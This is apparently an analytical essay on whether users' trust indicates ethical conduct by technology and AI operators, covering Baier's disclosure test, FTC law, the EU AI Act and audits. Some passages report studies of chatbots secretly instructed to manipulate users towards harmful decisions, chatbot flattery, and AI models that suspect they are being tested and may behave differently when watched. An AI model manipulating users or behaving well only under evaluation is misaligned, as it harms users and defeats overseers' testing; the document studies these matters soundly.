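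But many affected people are hard to reach. An operator has a list of its users but often no list of the other people its system affects. The FTC had to order SpyFone to notify the owners of phones where its software had been installed. Even a well-meant questionnaire could endanger these owners, because the software let buyers read messages on the phone, and a stalker might see the questionnaire before his victim did. Other affected people are too young or too ill to answer, or won't apply for their first loan until years from now.

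People who can answer a survey may not know that a system has affected them. Before 2019, a survey of every patient at the hospital would have asked about a score that many had never heard of. Researchers could have told them the facts first, but only after someone had discovered those facts. Obermeyer and colleagues could do so only because they had unusual access to the software's inputs, predictions and target. Once such an investigation is done, a survey can show what patients think of the findings, but it cannot replace the investigation.

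Even if everyone affected could be reached and were fully informed, their answers would still conflict. A subscription to pcTattletale covered three devices, so one buyer could watch three people. If the buyer rates the service at 7 and each of the three people watched rates it at 1, the average is 2.5. If two jealous relatives each buy a subscription to watch the same woman, and the ratings follow the same pattern, the average is (7 + 7 + 1) / 3, or 5. The average has doubled, although the woman is no better off than the three people in the first case and has two people spying on her.

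Giving every affected person a veto, so that a single low rating would count against a system, goes too far the other way. A full clinic has to move someone's routine appointment to make room for an urgent patient. That person may be annoyed and trust the clinic less, even if it acted correctly, explained the change and found them another time the same week.

Weighing these answers requires deciding what each person is owed. The urgent patient has the stronger claim to today's appointment, and the displaced patient has a claim to a prompt replacement. The stalker has no claim to watch anyone, so his satisfaction should not count. Trust ratings cannot settle what people are owed, because they measure how strongly people feel, not whether they are entitled to what they want.

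A more promising survey would ask people to judge a system without knowing which side of it they would be on. Few people would accept pcTattletale if they were as likely to be its target as its buyer, but many would accept a clinic that moves routine appointments to make room for emergencies. This survey would measure people's moral judgment of how the system treats everyone, rather than their trust in it, and their answers would be only as good as the facts they were given.

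## Whether trust would survive disclosure

Giving people the facts before asking for their opinion could also make user trust a better proxy for ethical behaviour. A researcher can ask users whether they would still trust a system if they knew how it keeps their trust, instead of asking whether they trust it. Users might trust the navigation company that secretly sells location records, but say they would not if they knew about the sales.

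Disclosure should make trust a better indicator of ethical conduct because it lowers the share of unethical products that users trust. In the earlier example of 60 ethical and 40 unethical products, high trust raised the probability that a product was ethical only from 60% to 71%. Suppose full disclosure cut the share of ethical products with high trust from 80% to 75%, and the share of unethical products with high trust from 50% to 15%. Then 45 ethical products and 6 unethical ones would have high trust, and the probability that a highly trusted product was ethical would be 88%.

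### Baier's test

Baier proposed a test of this kind in 1986, using the example of a husband who trusts his wife to bring up their children. He suspects she disagrees with him about how to raise them, but he controls the money and expects her to comply for fear of losing his support. She does as she thinks best when she can hide it. Both may be sensible to carry on, but Baier thinks something in the relationship is "morally rotten".

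Her first version of the test covers only cases like this one. A trust relationship is morally decent if it can continue without threats against the trusted party and without that party hiding breaches of trust.

Threats and cover-ups both work less well once the other side knows about them. If the wife realises that her husband is counting on her fear, she will look for ways to become less vulnerable, and if he realises that she is counting on his gullibility, he will become less gullible. Baier concludes that a trust relationship is bad to the extent that either side relies on qualities in the other that would weaken if the other knew of this reliance. Fear and ignorance usually weaken in this way, while love, concern for a common good and professional pride usually don't, and may grow stronger. A nurse who learns that her patients count on her pride in her work has no reason to take less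 pride in it. Generosity may or may not weaken, since people may resent others for counting on it if they get none in return.

The test requires only that the two sides could share this knowledge without damaging the relationship, not that they tell each other everything. Adrian Piper's discussion in *Baier's Hume* also separates rational trust from morally decent trust. The husband's trust may be rational, since the threat works, but it is not decent. The employer who treats women well for the sake of his daydreams also fails the test, because their trust would not survive if they learned his motive.

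### Three products

Applying the test to a product means asking what the operator relies on in its users and what users rely on in the operator. The table does this for three imaginary products.

| Product | What keeps users' trust | Facts to disclose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feed that holds attention through compulsion | Users find it hard to stop, and believe the feed shows them what they want | What the ranking software maximises, and how many users scroll for longer than they intend | Fails if users' trust depends on that belief; less clear for the compulsion |
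| A free app that sells location data | Users don't know about the sale, or have forgotten it | Who buys the data, what buyers can learn from it, and how much the app earns | Fails, unless users would knowingly accept the bargain |
| A medical tool | The maker's professional pride, and regular audits | Error rates for each group of patients, who audits the tool, and who pays them | Passes, if the pride and the audits are real |

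The location app is the simplest case. An operator that buries the sale of location data in the terms of service probably expects users to object. One that stated on the app's first screen that it covers its costs by selling this data might keep users' trust, though it would probably have fewer users.

The feed is harder to judge. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, the people most satisfied with their news feeds felt in control of them. One said, "I and I alone curate my own feed and content". If a company's software in fact chooses most of what such a user sees, learning this could weaken her trust. Knowing about compulsion, by contrast, may not weaken it. Smokers know that tobacco companies rely on addiction, and many keep smoking. Read literally, the test might therefore excuse compulsion, which seems wrong.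 It works better when applied to trust rather than use. A smoker may keep buying cigarettes without trusting the manufacturer with his health, and a user may keep scrolling after she has stopped believing that the company cares how she spends her time.

The audits of the medical tool look like a threat, so it could fail Baier's first version. But she accepts that fear has a proper place in some kinds of trust, such as trusting fellow citizens not to commit open crimes. In her 1991 Tanner lectures, she also describes trusting as being willing to "delay the accounting for a while", which a hospital can do by letting the maker use its judgment and examining the results later. The effect of disclosure depends on how much of the maker's care comes from the audits. If the maker is careful only where auditors look, learning that hospitals rely on the audits shows it where it can cut corners, but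 this knowledge does no damage if its engineers would be careful anyway.

Facts about the maker may matter more to doctors than an account of how the tool works. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) describes a project by Cech and Wagner in which residents of a Vienna district helped create a tool for estimating their carbon footprints. The residents trusted the tool largely because researchers, rather than a company seeking profit, had made it. Detailed explanations of the calculations made little difference. If doctors trust a medical tool for similar reasons, the disclosure should include who owns its maker.

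### Learning that a feed is filtered

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, showed 40 Facebook users what the site had left out of their feeds. Their software, FeedVis, placed everything a user's friends had posted beside the posts Facebook had selected. Twenty-five of the 40 had not known that Facebook left anything out. Some participants had thought that a friend whose posts were missing had stopped posting, or did not feel close enough to share things with them.

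Many were surprised and angry, especially when they had missed posts from family or close friends. But by the end of the session, more than half had come to appreciate the filter. Much of what it hid was of little interest to them, such as birthday messages between other people. Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 answered a follow-up email. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with their feeds as before, and six were less satisfied. One participant had stopped using Facebook because she felt she "was being lied to".

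These results suggest that most users' goodwill can recover from an unpleasant discovery. However, the study had no comparison group, and a quarter of the participants did not reply to the follow-up, which asked about satisfaction rather than trust. Most who replied had also changed how they used Facebook, often to influence what they saw, so they may have been pleased with their new control. More importantly, Baier's test requires users to know the company's motive, which FeedVis did not reveal. Participants could see that the birthday messages were missing, but not whether Facebook ranked posts to inform them or to keep them scrolling.

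In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) tested how the amount of disclosure affects trust. The study randomly assigned 103 learners in an online course to three groups, all of whom received essay grades based on marks from other learners. One group saw only the final grade. Another also read that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for harsh or lenient markers. A third read this explanation and also saw the original marks. The table gives their average trust in the grading system, from 0 to 6.

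| | Grade only | Grade and explanation | Grade, explanation and original marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade lower than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| Grade about as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system more when they received an explanation, but not when they also saw the original marks. The system graded everyone in the same way, so these differences in trust did not come from differences in its fairness. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures may have confused people or drawn their attention back to the disappointing grade. If so, trust can fall after disclosure even when the operator was not exploiting anyone's ignorance. The groups were small, though. The trust score also included a question about how well learners understood the grading, so a clear explanation could have raised the score without making anyone more confident that the system was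 fair.

### Learning what a chatbot is trying to do

Two experiments from 2026 disclosed a chatbot's aims, which is closer to what Baier had in mind. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group received no disclosure, another saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including an order to conceal its persuasive goal.

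Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no disclosure and by 13.1 among those who saw only the label, which told them what nearly all of them already knew. It rose by 6.3 among those who saw the instructions, so seeing them halved the chatbot's influence. This group also felt less warmly towards the chatbot and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign than people who saw only the label.

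Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, studied a more harmful deception. They asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot secretly instructed to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them received a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, these participants saw tags on its manipulative replies, which they could open to see the tactic and the hidden aim.

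| | No disclosure | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, in points out of 100 | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Trust that the chatbot had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |

Disclosure lowered ratings of the chatbot's ethics, the subject of the disclosure, by 0.85 standard deviations. Ratings of its capability and users' intention to follow its advice each fell less, by 0.52. Some users who had lost trust in the chatbot may therefore still have planned to act on its advice. Users who saw the disclosures confronted the chatbot about its motives in only 4.6% of their messages.

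In both experiments, the chatbot deserved the loss of trust or warmth. But neither experiment included similar disclosures about an honest chatbot, so the results cannot show how well the test separates good products from bad ones. If a notice about possible manipulation made people suspicious of any chatbot, a fall in trust would be weak evidence against a particular one. After Smith and colleagues revealed the deception, participants' trust in AI assistants in general also fell, even among those who had received no disclosure during the conversation. Honest operators may therefore lose some trust when users learn about a dishonest one.

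The effect on trust was much larger than in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, where a general warning about flattery lowered moral trust by less than 0.2 standard deviations. They suggest that people may think such a warning applies to others but not to themselves. The tags in the later study were harder to dismiss because they pointed to particular phrases in the user's own conversation. The chatbots in the two studies behaved too differently for a clean comparison, but a disclosure probably works better when it concerns what the system has done to the person reading it.

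Such disclosures are hard to produce without the operator's help. Smith and colleagues took their tags from the chatbot's record of which tactics it planned to use. When they asked a language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, its answers hardly matched those of human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other.

### Explaining a decision

Explanations of AI decisions disclose how a system reached a particular result, but they do not reliably raise trust. Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, so explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

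Even when explanations raise trust, they may not make it better informed. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that people shown charts of an AI system's decisions felt they understood the system better, and trusted it more, when a language model had added a written explanation. But *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people often paid little attention to what explanations said, particularly when the AI agreed with them. Participants who knew little about AI were easily persuaded to give up a correct answer for a misleading suggestion. One study that Atf and Lewis describe found that explanations raised trust more for false claims than for true ones.

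A lender could explain every decision accurately and still fail Baier's test. Suppose it tells an applicant how her income and debts affected its offer, but not that it expects her to accept a bad rate because she doesn't know she could get a better one elsewhere. Her trust may rise after the explanation but collapse if she learns what the lender left out.

### Users who would accept too much

Baier calls her test "quite noncommittal" about which kinds of reliance people will accept. She assumes that most people have enough pride to object when others exploit their fear or ignorance, and admits that if they do not, "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust" could pass the test.

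Some users accept a great deal. One participant in the FeedVis study compared themselves to a mouse in Facebook's experiment but was "okay with it" in exchange for a free service. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some people who noticed ChatGPT's flattery could no longer trust its judgments, while others welcomed it, and many used the chatbot as an accessible source of therapeutic support. A lonely person might keep trusting a flattering chatbot after full disclosure because nobody else listens to them.

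Such acceptance does not always mean the test is flawed, because someone who understands a bargain and has good alternatives may reasonably accept terms that others would refuse. It is difficult to distinguish that person from someone who accepts because they are resigned or dependent. A researcher could ask users whether they would choose the same product if they could take their contacts and photos elsewhere, but people who have long expected nothing better may find that hard to imagine.

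*When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* gives a stricter version of the test, for how medical professionals may influence patients' decisions. The influence must not be one that would cause *justified* resentment if disclosed, and it must not abuse a position of superior power. This version deals with resigned users, because resentment can be justified even if they don't feel it. It also covers open domination. If a courier firm tells its drivers that it sells data about their movements and that anyone who objects can find another job, it has abused its power even though it concealed nothing.

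The stricter version is a better moral principle but a worse measure. Researchers can survey users to find out whether they resent a practice, but deciding whether they would be justified in resenting it requires a view about what the operator owes them. A researcher who takes such a view is judging the operator's conduct directly rather than using users' trust as a proxy.

### Too much to know, and too fragile to inspect

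Under Baier's test, users need to know what the operator relies on to keep their trust, which is much less than a full description of the system. For the location app, this takes one sentence: "We make money by selling records of where you go, and most of our users don't know." An operator might reply with 80 pages of disclosures, but most users would ignore them, and no user could take in everything relevant about a large system.

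A researcher could test whether trust would survive disclosure without informing every user. The researcher could randomly choose 500 users, disclose the facts to half of them, and compare the two groups' trust. If the averages were 5.8 without the facts and 5.6 with them, most of the trust would have survived. If they were 5.8 and 2.9, the operator would have been relying heavily on users' ignorance. The researcher would still have to obtain the facts and check them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure of purpose can mislead because it depends on what the operator reports, and argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

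Baier herself also worries that trust is "a fragile plant" whose roots may not survive inspection, even if they were healthy beforehand. A couple who questioned each other every week about why they stayed together might soon have less reason to stay. She therefore suggests that it may be wiser to use the test only where some distrust already exists, but admits that this is a risky bet on the justice of existing relationships. Inspection is less risky for a product with millions of users than for a marriage, since a researcher can question a few hundred people and leave the rest alone. It also seems wrong to wait for distrust when an operator could be hiding the facts that would cause it.

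The test fits long relationships better than short ones. Baier admits that it barely applies to brief encounters, such as trusting a stranger in a library. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question about a train has hardly any relationship to disclose, although a wrong answer could still make her miss the train. The test also ignores outsiders, so a stalkerware company and its customer could pass it while the person under surveillance knows nothing.

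### Informed consent and informed trust

Baier's test resembles informed consent, the rule that a doctor or researcher must tell people about the risks, benefits and alternatives before asking for their agreement. Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, as when it turns "a theft into a gift", an example from *Moving from 'fully' to 'appropriately' informed consent in genomics*. The article notes that informed consent has no generally agreed moral justification, although textbooks mostly appeal to respect for autonomy.

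People think that information makes consent more valid. In *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs*, participants rated a woman's consent to donate her eggs to research at an average of 6.49 out of 7 when she had received specific information, 5.79 when she had received broad information and 4.87 when she had received none. Yet people often consent without using the information they have. *Participation in environmental health research by placenta donation* found that many donors signed the form without reading the material, because they trusted the researcher in front of them.

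*All you Need is Trust?*, a study of attitudes to genomic research in Sri Lanka, suggests that "informed trust" might be a basis for consent where few people could follow the science. Donors would need good reasons to trust the researchers, but would not need to understand genetics. The proposal is tentative, and it leaves open how researchers could show that they are trustworthy without exploiting whatever already makes people trust them. Baier's test could help to separate the two. It should do no harm to tell donors that a researcher relies on their trust in her record of handling samples properly, but some donors who trust her because she wears a white coat may think again if they learn that she wears it for that reason.

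Whether a user gave informed consent does not settle whether her trust would survive disclosure. She might read an accurate notice about the sale of her location data, agree to it, and forget about it within a month. Her consent was informed, but the operator may now be relying on her forgetfulness, and a reminder could end her trust. The placenta donors may be in the opposite position, since their consent was poorly informed but their trust might well survive a full account of the research. Baier's test therefore also covers what sustains a relationship after consent is given.

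Asking whether trust would survive disclosure can also be useful where consent means little. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* points out that people cannot meaningfully consent to a government's use of AI in welfare or policing if the government offers no alternative. One can still ask whether claimants would trust a welfare office if they knew how it used AI, although their dependence on the office could distort the answer.

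But even if users' trust would survive disclosure, an operator still needs their permission. Suppose a navigation company tells a sample of its users that it plans to sell their location records, and 90% say they would trust it just as much. The company does not have the consent of the other 10%, or of anyone outside the sample. It would have to ask each user before selling her records, and accept a refusal.

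## Other evidence of ethical conduct

If a navigation company sells its users' location records without asking them, its contract with the buyer and its payment records will show the sale. An investigator who has these documents can judge the sale without knowing how much anyone trusts the company. Users still matter because they often notice a problem before an investigator knows where to look.

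### Deception and unfairness in law

American consumer protection law tests a company's conduct for deception, which concerns what the company leads people to expect, and for unfairness, which concerns injuries people cannot reasonably avoid.

The FTC (1983) treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency does not have to show that the practice fooled anybody. Companies are not liable for every misunderstanding, so a bakery may sell Danish pastry made in America even if a few customers think it comes from Denmark. But small print may not be enough to correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline.

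Under the FTC's policy statement of 1980, a practice is unfair if it causes a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. Lost money usually counts as substantial. A small harm to many people can also count, but emotional distress ordinarily does not. In one case cited in the statement, salesmen took people's furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy services or parts. The owners knew by then what was going on, but could not reasonably avoid the harm.

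A practice can be deceptive without being unfair, or the reverse. Suppose a reading app promises never to share its users' histories and then gives them to a university. The app has deceived its users if the promise influenced their choice of app, even if none of them loses anything. A carmaker that openly sells driving data deceives nobody, but it may still treat drivers unfairly if their insurance premiums rise as a result and every other carmaker sells the data too.

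Neither test covers everything unethical. The FTC once listed a further criterion, whether conduct was immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous. In 1980 it dropped this as a separate ground for action because such conduct "will almost always injure consumers or violate public policy as well". That is doubtful, because the Ring employee wronged the women he watched before any of them had lost money or felt distress. The unfairness test covers his conduct at that stage only if a loss of privacy is itself a substantial injury. The test also weighs harm against benefits. A practice that cost 1,000 people $50 each and saved a million others $1 each might pass, even though the 1,000 could have good reason to complain.

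A 2003 FTC speech describes how the agency misused its unfairness powers in the 1970s and then almost entirely avoided using them in the 1990s. Because enforcement has varied, the lack of a case against a company is weak evidence that it has behaved well.

The FTC's policy on deception includes a limited version of the argument from user trust. The FTC is cautious about bringing cases over products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because sellers who depend on repeat purchases have little incentive to mislead. The same caution would make little sense for the sale of location records, because customers cannot detect such sales by using an app.

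### General Motors under both tests

The General Motors case shows how the tests apply to a data practice. According to Hunton's *FTC issues proposed order against GM and OnStar*, the FTC's complaint alleged that the company's Smart Driver feature recorded every instance of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. General Motors sold this data to consumer reporting agencies, and insurers used the agencies' reports to set rates and refuse cover.

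If the allegations are true, the practice was deceptive. The enrolment process was misleading, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC finalizes GM OnStar order over geolocation data practices* notes that, according to the FTC, drivers often did not understand that they had enrolled. The omission was material because a reasonable driver would want to know that braking hard to avoid a dog could affect her insurance.

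The practice also looks unfair. Paying more for insurance, or losing it, is a substantial injury, and drivers could not avoid a sale they did not know about. Careful drivers may benefit when insurers can identify them, which would be the company's best defence, but they could get that benefit without a hidden sale. In its reply to public comments on the settlement, the FTC pointed out that drivers can still send their data directly to insurers, through phone apps and onboard devices, in return for discounts.

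General Motors settled, so no court ruled on the allegations, but the settlement creates duties that outsiders can check. According to the FTC, for 20 years the company must obtain drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their vehicles, with exceptions such as giving a car's location to emergency services. It must also let people request a copy of their data and ask for its deletion. An inspector could request a deletion and check whether the record disappears, whereas a survey could only measure whether drivers expect it to.

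Consumers helped start the case. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that their complaints, along with press coverage and private lawsuits, brought the practice to public attention well before the FTC acted. A driver who complained about an unexplained increase in her premium did not need to know how her insurer had got the data, because investigators could work that out.

### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

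The FTC is using its consumer protection powers to examine AI companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency launched an inquiry in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models.

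On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands and that more organisations would follow. Each company received about 50 pages of demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

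The agency had not announced charges against either company when it sent these demands for evidence, so the inquiry alone is little reason to think that either has broken the law. Anthropic had also warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny.

A company's marketing materials and incident records could be far more informative than a survey of chatbot users, because comparing them shows whether the product did what customers were led to expect. If a company advertised a safeguard that its staff knew had failed, it may have deceived customers who are still satisfied.

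### Duties like a doctor's or a lawyer's

The FTC's tests mostly treat customers as shoppers who can look after themselves once they have the facts. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, thinks this is the wrong model for companies that hold a great deal of personal data. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), he compares them to fiduciaries such as doctors and lawyers, whom the law requires to act in the interests of the people they serve. A client tells her lawyer things that could ruin her and depends on the lawyer's work, though she cannot easily judge it. Users are in a similar position, since a large platform knows a lot about them and they know very little about what it does.

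Balkin proposes that such companies owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. The duties would be lighter than a doctor's. A search engine would not have to warn someone who looks up a persistent cough, and it could still earn money from advertising. But a company could not encourage people to trust it with their data and then use the data against them. In an article with Jonathan Zittrain, he gives the example of a map service that presents a route as the best one because a restaurant along the way has paid for it.

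A duty of loyalty could cover wrongs that the unfairness test does not. Traditionally, a trustee who makes a secret profit from his position must hand it over even if the beneficiary has lost nothing. A navigation company with the same duty would have to give up its earnings from selling location records, even if no driver had lost money.

Lina Khan and David Pozen object to the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and a platform funded by advertising earns more when users stay longer and reveal more. Doctors may have conflicts of interest too, but their profession does not depend on keeping patients for as long as possible. They therefore think a serious duty to users would conflict with the platform's whole business, while a duty weak enough to avoid that conflict would achieve little. Khan and Pozen also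 fear that the proposal would distract lawmakers from the power of the largest companies and give those companies a flattering title.

In response to the point about shareholders, Balkin argues that directors have to obey the law while they pursue profit, and a duty to users would be part of the law. A carmaker's directors, for example, cannot leave out the seat belts to please investors. This answers the legal objection fairly well, but the practical one remains, because a company that profits from breaking a vague duty has a strong incentive to interpret it narrowly. A specific rule, such as a ban on selling location records, leaves less room for interpretation.

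Loyalty to users also does not by itself protect other people. A tenant-screening service could be completely loyal to the landlords who use it while rejecting every applicant who had ever complained about damp.

### "Trustworthy AI" in Europe

The European Commission's expert group tried to cover everyone AI affects. Its 2019 guidelines say that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and they start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means that people should be able to find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it reached a decision. The group turned the principles into seven requirements:

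- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability.

Most of these requirements concern conduct that someone could examine. For a system that detects skin cancer, an assessor could test its accuracy on dark skin, check where its training images came from, and find out whether a doctor can overrule it. Metzinger's complaint that only people can be trustworthy does not affect these checks, since the list could be renamed "requirements for responsible developers" and used in the same way.

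Unlike the guidelines, which were voluntary, the EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding. It sorts AI systems by risk, banning some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and imposing detailed requirements on high-risk ones, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. Developers of high-risk systems must reduce the risks until they can judge the remaining risk acceptable.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the Act conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. A system either passes or fails the legal requirements, whereas trustworthiness comes in degrees and can change. Experts also largely decide which risks are acceptable, often within the company that built the system, and the people who bear those risks may disagree. Laux and colleagues doubt that the Act will produce public trust, and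 warn that people's trust may not match how trustworthy the systems are.

Suppose a lender's credit-scoring system rejects 2% of good applicants. An assessor may reasonably accept this if every alternative makes more mistakes. But the assessment is little evidence of whether the lender will correct an error when an applicant complains, or admit next year that the rate has risen to 5%. Both depend on the lender's willingness to do what it should, which is part of trustworthiness. A defender of the Act could reply that regulators have to set a limit somewhere, and that a maximum level of risk is easier to enforce than good character. That is a fair defence of the requirements, but it doesn't justify treating a pass as proof that people should trust the lender.

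### Audits, incident records and outcomes

An auditor can test the lender directly. She might submit 200 pairs of invented applications that are identical except that one address is in a rich district and the other in a poor one. If the lender approves 140 of the applications from rich districts and 104 of those from poor ones, the address has changed the approval rate by 18 percentage points. A real applicant could not discover this because she sees only the reply to her own application.

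Outcome data can reveal a double standard even without such a test. Suppose that among borrowers who only just qualified, 8% from the rich district fail to repay, compared with 3% from the poor one. The lender has apparently demanded more of the poor district's applicants, because it accepted only those who were much safer. The comparison should be between borrowers near the cut-off, because a district with many very safe borrowers could have a low overall rate of failure even if the lender applied the same standard to everybody. Nobody knows whether the people the lender refused would have repaid, and no analysis can fully make up for this missing data.

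Incident records show what an operator knew and how it responded. In 2017, an investigator would have learned more about Facebook's conduct from a record of what the company already knew about Kogan than from its high trust ratings.

Incident counts can mislead. A company with 40 recorded incidents and ten million users has four per million users, while one with four incidents and 200,000 users has 20 per million. Even these rates reflect how carefully staff look for and record problems. If regulators punished companies simply for having long records, companies would learn to record fewer incidents. It is often more informative to pick a few known incidents and check whether the company recorded them promptly, told the people affected and fixed the cause.

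An auditor's findings depend on what the auditor can access. An operator that pays for its own audit may choose which documents the auditor sees, as in the earlier example of the navigation company that deceived its auditor. An outsider who lacked Obermeyer and colleagues' access and could only submit test cases to the hospital's software might have found that it forecast costs accurately and investigated no further.

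### Systems that suspect a test

A product may also behave differently during a test than in normal use. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

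Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but AI models can come to suspect a test without anyone intending it. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than the company's other recent models. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. Good behaviour in a test could therefore partly be a response to the test, although the suspicion does not show that the model is hiding anything.

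Suppose a model misbehaves in two of 100 test conversations, and both failures are among the 40 in which its output did not mention that it might be in a test. The failure rate is 2% overall but 5% in those 40. The rate in ordinary use may be higher still, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, and companies can examine samples of real conversations. Examining real conversations avoids an artificial test but gives the company another reason to read what its users write, so it needs its own privacy protections.

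### Whether monitoring replaces trust

Some people object that monitoring can never build trust because it replaces trust, as it does for a driver who inspects every packet of data leaving her phone. And if an operator behaves well only because it expects any misbehaviour to be caught, monitoring reveals little about how it would behave unobserved.

Monitoring can also make conduct worse. O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures that detailed targets and audits can draw professionals away from the people they should serve. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, describes an experiment in which one player could either let another decide freely how much to give or require a minimum. Many of the second players gave less when the first imposed the minimum, apparently because they took it as a sign of distrust. A company's engineers may react similarly when an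 auditor treats them as suspects.

The objection is right about the nature of trust, but it is less of a problem for someone who wants to know whether an operator behaves ethically, since she does not need to increase anyone's trust. If an audit shows that a company deletes location records on time, the drivers are better off even if they now have less to take on trust.

In practice, users still need to rely on trust when a company is monitored. Most never see the records, so they have to trust the auditor, who inspects only a sample. If an auditor inspects a random 5% of a company's records, and an abuse has affected 60 of them, the chance that she finds at least one is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If the abuse has affected only five records, the chance is about 23%. The fewer records an abuse affects, the more its potential victims depend on the company's honesty. A company that has reported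 abuses its auditors missed has given people some evidence of that honesty.

### Facebook's "bad for the world" surveys

Users can provide more than a trust score if researchers ask them about things they have seen. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes how Facebook asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that many people saw were more likely to be rated "bad for the world". Popularity was therefore a poor sign of merit in users' own judgment.

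Facebook's staff then trained a model to predict these answers. Roddy Lindsay explains in an opinion piece for The Information that the model's output, known inside the company as P(Bad for the World), was the probability that a user would rate a post as bad for the world. In a first experiment, the company used the model to push such posts down users' feeds. Users saw fewer objectionable posts, but they opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, the results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", which led the team to try a different approach.

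The second version demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. Invented numbers show why strength matters. Suppose a feed ranks posts by this score:

score = expected clicks × (1 − strength × probability that the post is bad for the world)

An angry rumour would get 100 clicks and has a 70% probability of being bad for the world. A useful local report would get 60 clicks and has a 10% probability of being bad. With a penalty strength of 0.8, the rumour scores 44 and the report about 55, so the report comes first. With a penalty strength of 0.3, they score 79 and about 58, so the rumour comes first.

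Facebook's second version left more objectionable posts in people's feeds, but it did not reduce visits or time spent, and the company approved it. A spokesman said that Facebook never changes its feed solely because of the effect on time spent. That may be true, but the internal summary shows that Facebook tried a weaker version because visits had fallen.

Lindsay argues that training algorithms on users' survey answers has enormous promise, if Facebook would accept a short-term loss. The survey question has advantages over a trust score. It is about a post the user has just seen, so she has something specific to judge, and it covers the post's effect on the world, so she can consider people who do not use Facebook. It also separates what she thinks is good from what she clicks on.

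Her answer still needs interpretation. She may call a post about a massacre "bad for the world" because the massacre was bad, even if the reporting was excellent, or condemn an accurate story because it hurts her party. If a company trained its feed on such answers for years, publishers would learn to make worthless posts look wholesome, just as a chatbot trained on thumbs-ups can learn to flatter. A company would have to check a sample of demoted posts against other evidence, such as whether their claims were true.

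Questions about different things suit different purposes.

| Question for users | What the answers can show | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| How much do you trust this company? | A general attitude, and any sudden change in it | Which product or practice the user has in mind |
| Was this post good or bad for the world? | A moral judgment of something she has seen | Practices she cannot see, such as the sale of her data |
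| Did anything go wrong, and when? | An event that an investigator can check | Harms she did not notice or blamed on something else |

Employees can answer questions that users can't. Roose and colleagues report that in November 2020 about half of Facebook's staff thought the company had a positive impact on the world, down from about three-quarters earlier that year. The staff may have been reacting to the news, but some had also seen the experiments.

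### A fall in trust as an alarm

A company can learn more from sudden changes in a general trust score than from its level alone. A high score may come from a famous brand, a pleasant design or a country's enthusiasm for technology. These rarely change much from week to week, so if trust drops sharply in a week, something new has probably happened, and the company can look for it. If rivals' scores drop at the same time, the cause may lie outside the company.

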